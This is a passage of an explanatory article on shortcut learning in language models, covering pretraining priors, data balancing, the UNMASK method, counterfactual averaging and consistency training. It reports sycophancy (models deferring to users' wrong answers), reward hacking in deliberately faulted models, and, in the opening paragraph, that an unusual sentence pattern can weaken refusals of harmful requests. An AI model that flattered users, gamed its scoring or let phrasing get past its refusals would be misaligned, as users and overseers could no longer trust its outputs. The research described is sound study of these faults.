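These gaps are hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates each model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording. A model will usually do better on close variants of questions it got right than of questions it got wrong, whether or not it has learned anything about sentence patterns. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on FlanV2. They didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering. They also report that an unusual sentence pattern can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

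### Pretraining as a prior

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so pretraining acts like a prior. Training a linear model finds the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, which is the fit with the smallest weights when training starts from zero.

The contractor's six invoices show how much the starting point matters. The smallest-weights fit predicted 450 dollars for Fernandez's two-hour job, when the correct price was 250. Suppose the model has already learned from other tradesmen's bills and starts at 80 dollars per hour and nothing per letter of the surname. If the fixed charge can adjust freely, the closest perfect fit is 90 dollars per hour and 10 per letter, and the prediction falls to 290 dollars. But if the earlier bills had led the model to start at 80 dollars per letter and nothing per hour, the prediction would be 610. All of these fits match the six invoices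 exactly, so the invoices can't correct a bad starting point.

A developer can also ask a language model to write a prior for another model, but the prior in the language model's pretrained weights affects its predictions either way.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example of pretraining helping on one task and failing on another. They fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and the more strongly pretrained RoBERTa, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. They then tested both on HANS, which is designed to catch models that assume one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". BERT got 52% right, about the same as guessing, and RoBERTa got 74%.

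The other task was to recognise toxic comments on the internet. In the training data, comments that mention certain identities are more often toxic, and a model that learns this will flag harmless comments that mention them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore measured accuracy separately for 16 groups of comments, the toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight identities. BERT's accuracy was 93% on average but 59% in its worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 56%.

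A likely explanation is that ordinary text contains many sentences that share words but differ in meaning, so more pretraining weakens the word-overlap rule. The same text contains plenty of abuse directed at particular groups, so more pretraining doesn't stop models from associating those groups with abuse.

Models can also use shortcuts without any fine-tuning for the task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether hospital notes showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. They then changed a single word giving the patient's gender, which they considered irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses. This changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, and the rate was highest for hypertension. Some of the changes may come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than from anything the model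 learned about men and women.

### Balancing the data

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to train on data in which it doesn't predict the label. For cows and camels, this means equal numbers of each animal on grass and on sand. Someone has to know what the shortcut is, record it for every example, and retrain the model.

Balancing can also bring back chance correlations, because it shrinks the dataset. Suppose we have photographs of 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, with 5% of the cows on sand and 5% of the camels on grass. A balanced set can then have only 50 examples of each combination, or 200 photographs in total, a tenth of the original number. With 200 examples and a million features, the strongest chance correlation is back at 0.37. One compromise is to use the balanced set only to retrain the final layer of a pretrained network, which has far fewer weights to fit, and leave the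 other layers unchanged.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava's paper is named after, looks for shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance:

1. An LLM reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
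2. A program runs every test on the data. It keeps the patterns associated with a label, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number tried, and then checks that the association also appears in held-out examples.
3. A different LLM edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and another one checks the edits.
4. If removing the pattern lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, the classifier relies on it.
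5. The program uses these patterns to divide the training data into balanced groups for retraining.

The first two steps find associations in the data, and the edits show which of them a model uses. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached the third step, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the remaining pattern, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold.

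On film reviews, UNMASK found many words strongly associated with the label, but the edits showed that BERT didn't depend on any of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because people express their opinion of a film through such words. If an edit removes "amazing" but keeps the praise, the classifier can still recognise a positive review. This is a reason to doubt Gardner and colleagues' rule that every association with a single word is spurious.

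For the toxic comments, the method recovered six of the eight identities without being given them, missing "male" and "female". Retraining the final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72% for BERT and from 56% to 72% for RoBERTa, but lowered BERT's average accuracy from 93% to 91%. A 2023 study that used human labels for the groups had reached 70%. On HANS, a different retraining method worked best, raising BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65%, though the result varied considerably between runs.

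Reducing one type of error can increase another. With one of the other retraining methods, using patterns from UNMASK instead of simple lists of insulting words made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about them.

UNMASK relies on an LLM's prior knowledge of the domain to decide which patterns shouldn't matter, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe the method as needing no human annotation. It also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a short test, such as a style of writing. An edit that removes one pattern may change something else, although people who checked 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 kept the correct label.

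Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Depending on the subject, the preference was associated with length, formatting, or how an answer opened. They didn't test whether any model trained on these preferences relies on such patterns.

### Averaging over edited versions

If retraining isn't possible, a user can remove a known shortcut while the model is in use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* by making one version of the input for each value of the shortcut and averaging the model's answers. For example, to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, they write each biography once about a man and once about a woman.

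This works because, under their assumptions, the shortcut shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{evidence from the content}+\log\frac{P(\text{gender}\mid\text{attorney})}{P(\text{gender}\mid\text{paralegal})}$$

Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. The last term is +2.94 for a man and −2.94 for a woman. If a biography's content alone gives a 73% probability of "attorney", the model will assign that label a probability of 98% for the male version and 13% for the female one. Averaging the two gives 55%, whatever the person's real gender.

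An equal average ranks people correctly, since stronger content always gives a higher average, but it pulls the probabilities towards the middle. The correct weights are 71% for the male version and 29% for the female one, because men have 71% of the biographies with this content in the training data and women have 29%. Using these weights recovers the 73%. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. If checks suggest the estimate is unreliable, they use equal weights.

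They tested the method on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights. One task was to identify attorneys, and the other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct when the user had added an opinion about it. For the fine-tuned models, they made the shortcut predict the label in training and reversed the association in the test. The table shows the average AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

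| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Attorneys, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Attorneys, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Averaging over versions | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | | |

The uncorrected models did far worse than guessing on the maths problems because they followed the user's opinion, which was usually wrong in this test. They did this even without fine-tuning, so they had already learned to defer to users. Averaging did about as well as balanced data in these tests, but balanced data did better on maths (0.79 to 0.68) when the fine-tuning had used only the examples' labels and not their text.

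Matton and colleagues' method needs no labelled data or changes to the model, but its users have to know the shortcut and all its possible values. They also need a way to edit the shortcut without changing anything else in the text. For the biographies, another language model does the editing. Such edits are easy when the shortcut is an opinion at the end of a question, but harder when it is something like social class, which many details of a text can reveal.

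### Correcting a shortcut nobody has identified

Sakib and colleagues tried to correct errors without knowing their cause. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one can calculate which answer it favours after each layer. If an early preference grows stronger in later layers, their method pushes the final answer towards it. If an early preference for "yes" stays flat, the method pushes the answer away from "yes". Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

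In Sakib and colleagues' tests on the hospital notes, the layer-based method fixed 17.7% of Llama's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. The layer-based method also reduced the share of hypertension answers that changed with the gender word from 53.5% to 38.0%.

Consistency training also needs no list of shortcuts. It trains a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question or across repeated attempts, often using the model's own outputs as training labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models deliberately given various faults. For one fault, the models were fine-tuned on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with particular ratings, and the association was reversed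 in the test. Across the five methods that generate new training labels, the fault became less frequent in 50% of 173 runs, as we'd expect if the training had no effect. Consistency alone can't remove this fault, because a model that always relies on "ambiance" is already consistent.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, became less frequent in 63% of consistency training runs. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, became less frequent in only 25% of 174 runs, so consistency training usually made it worse.

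Africa and Mani's sycophantic models had also learned a shortcut, although the two researchers treat sycophancy and spurious correlations as separate faults. They fine-tuned the models on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Agreeing with the user therefore always worked in training, but it failed in the test, where the user's answers were wrong.
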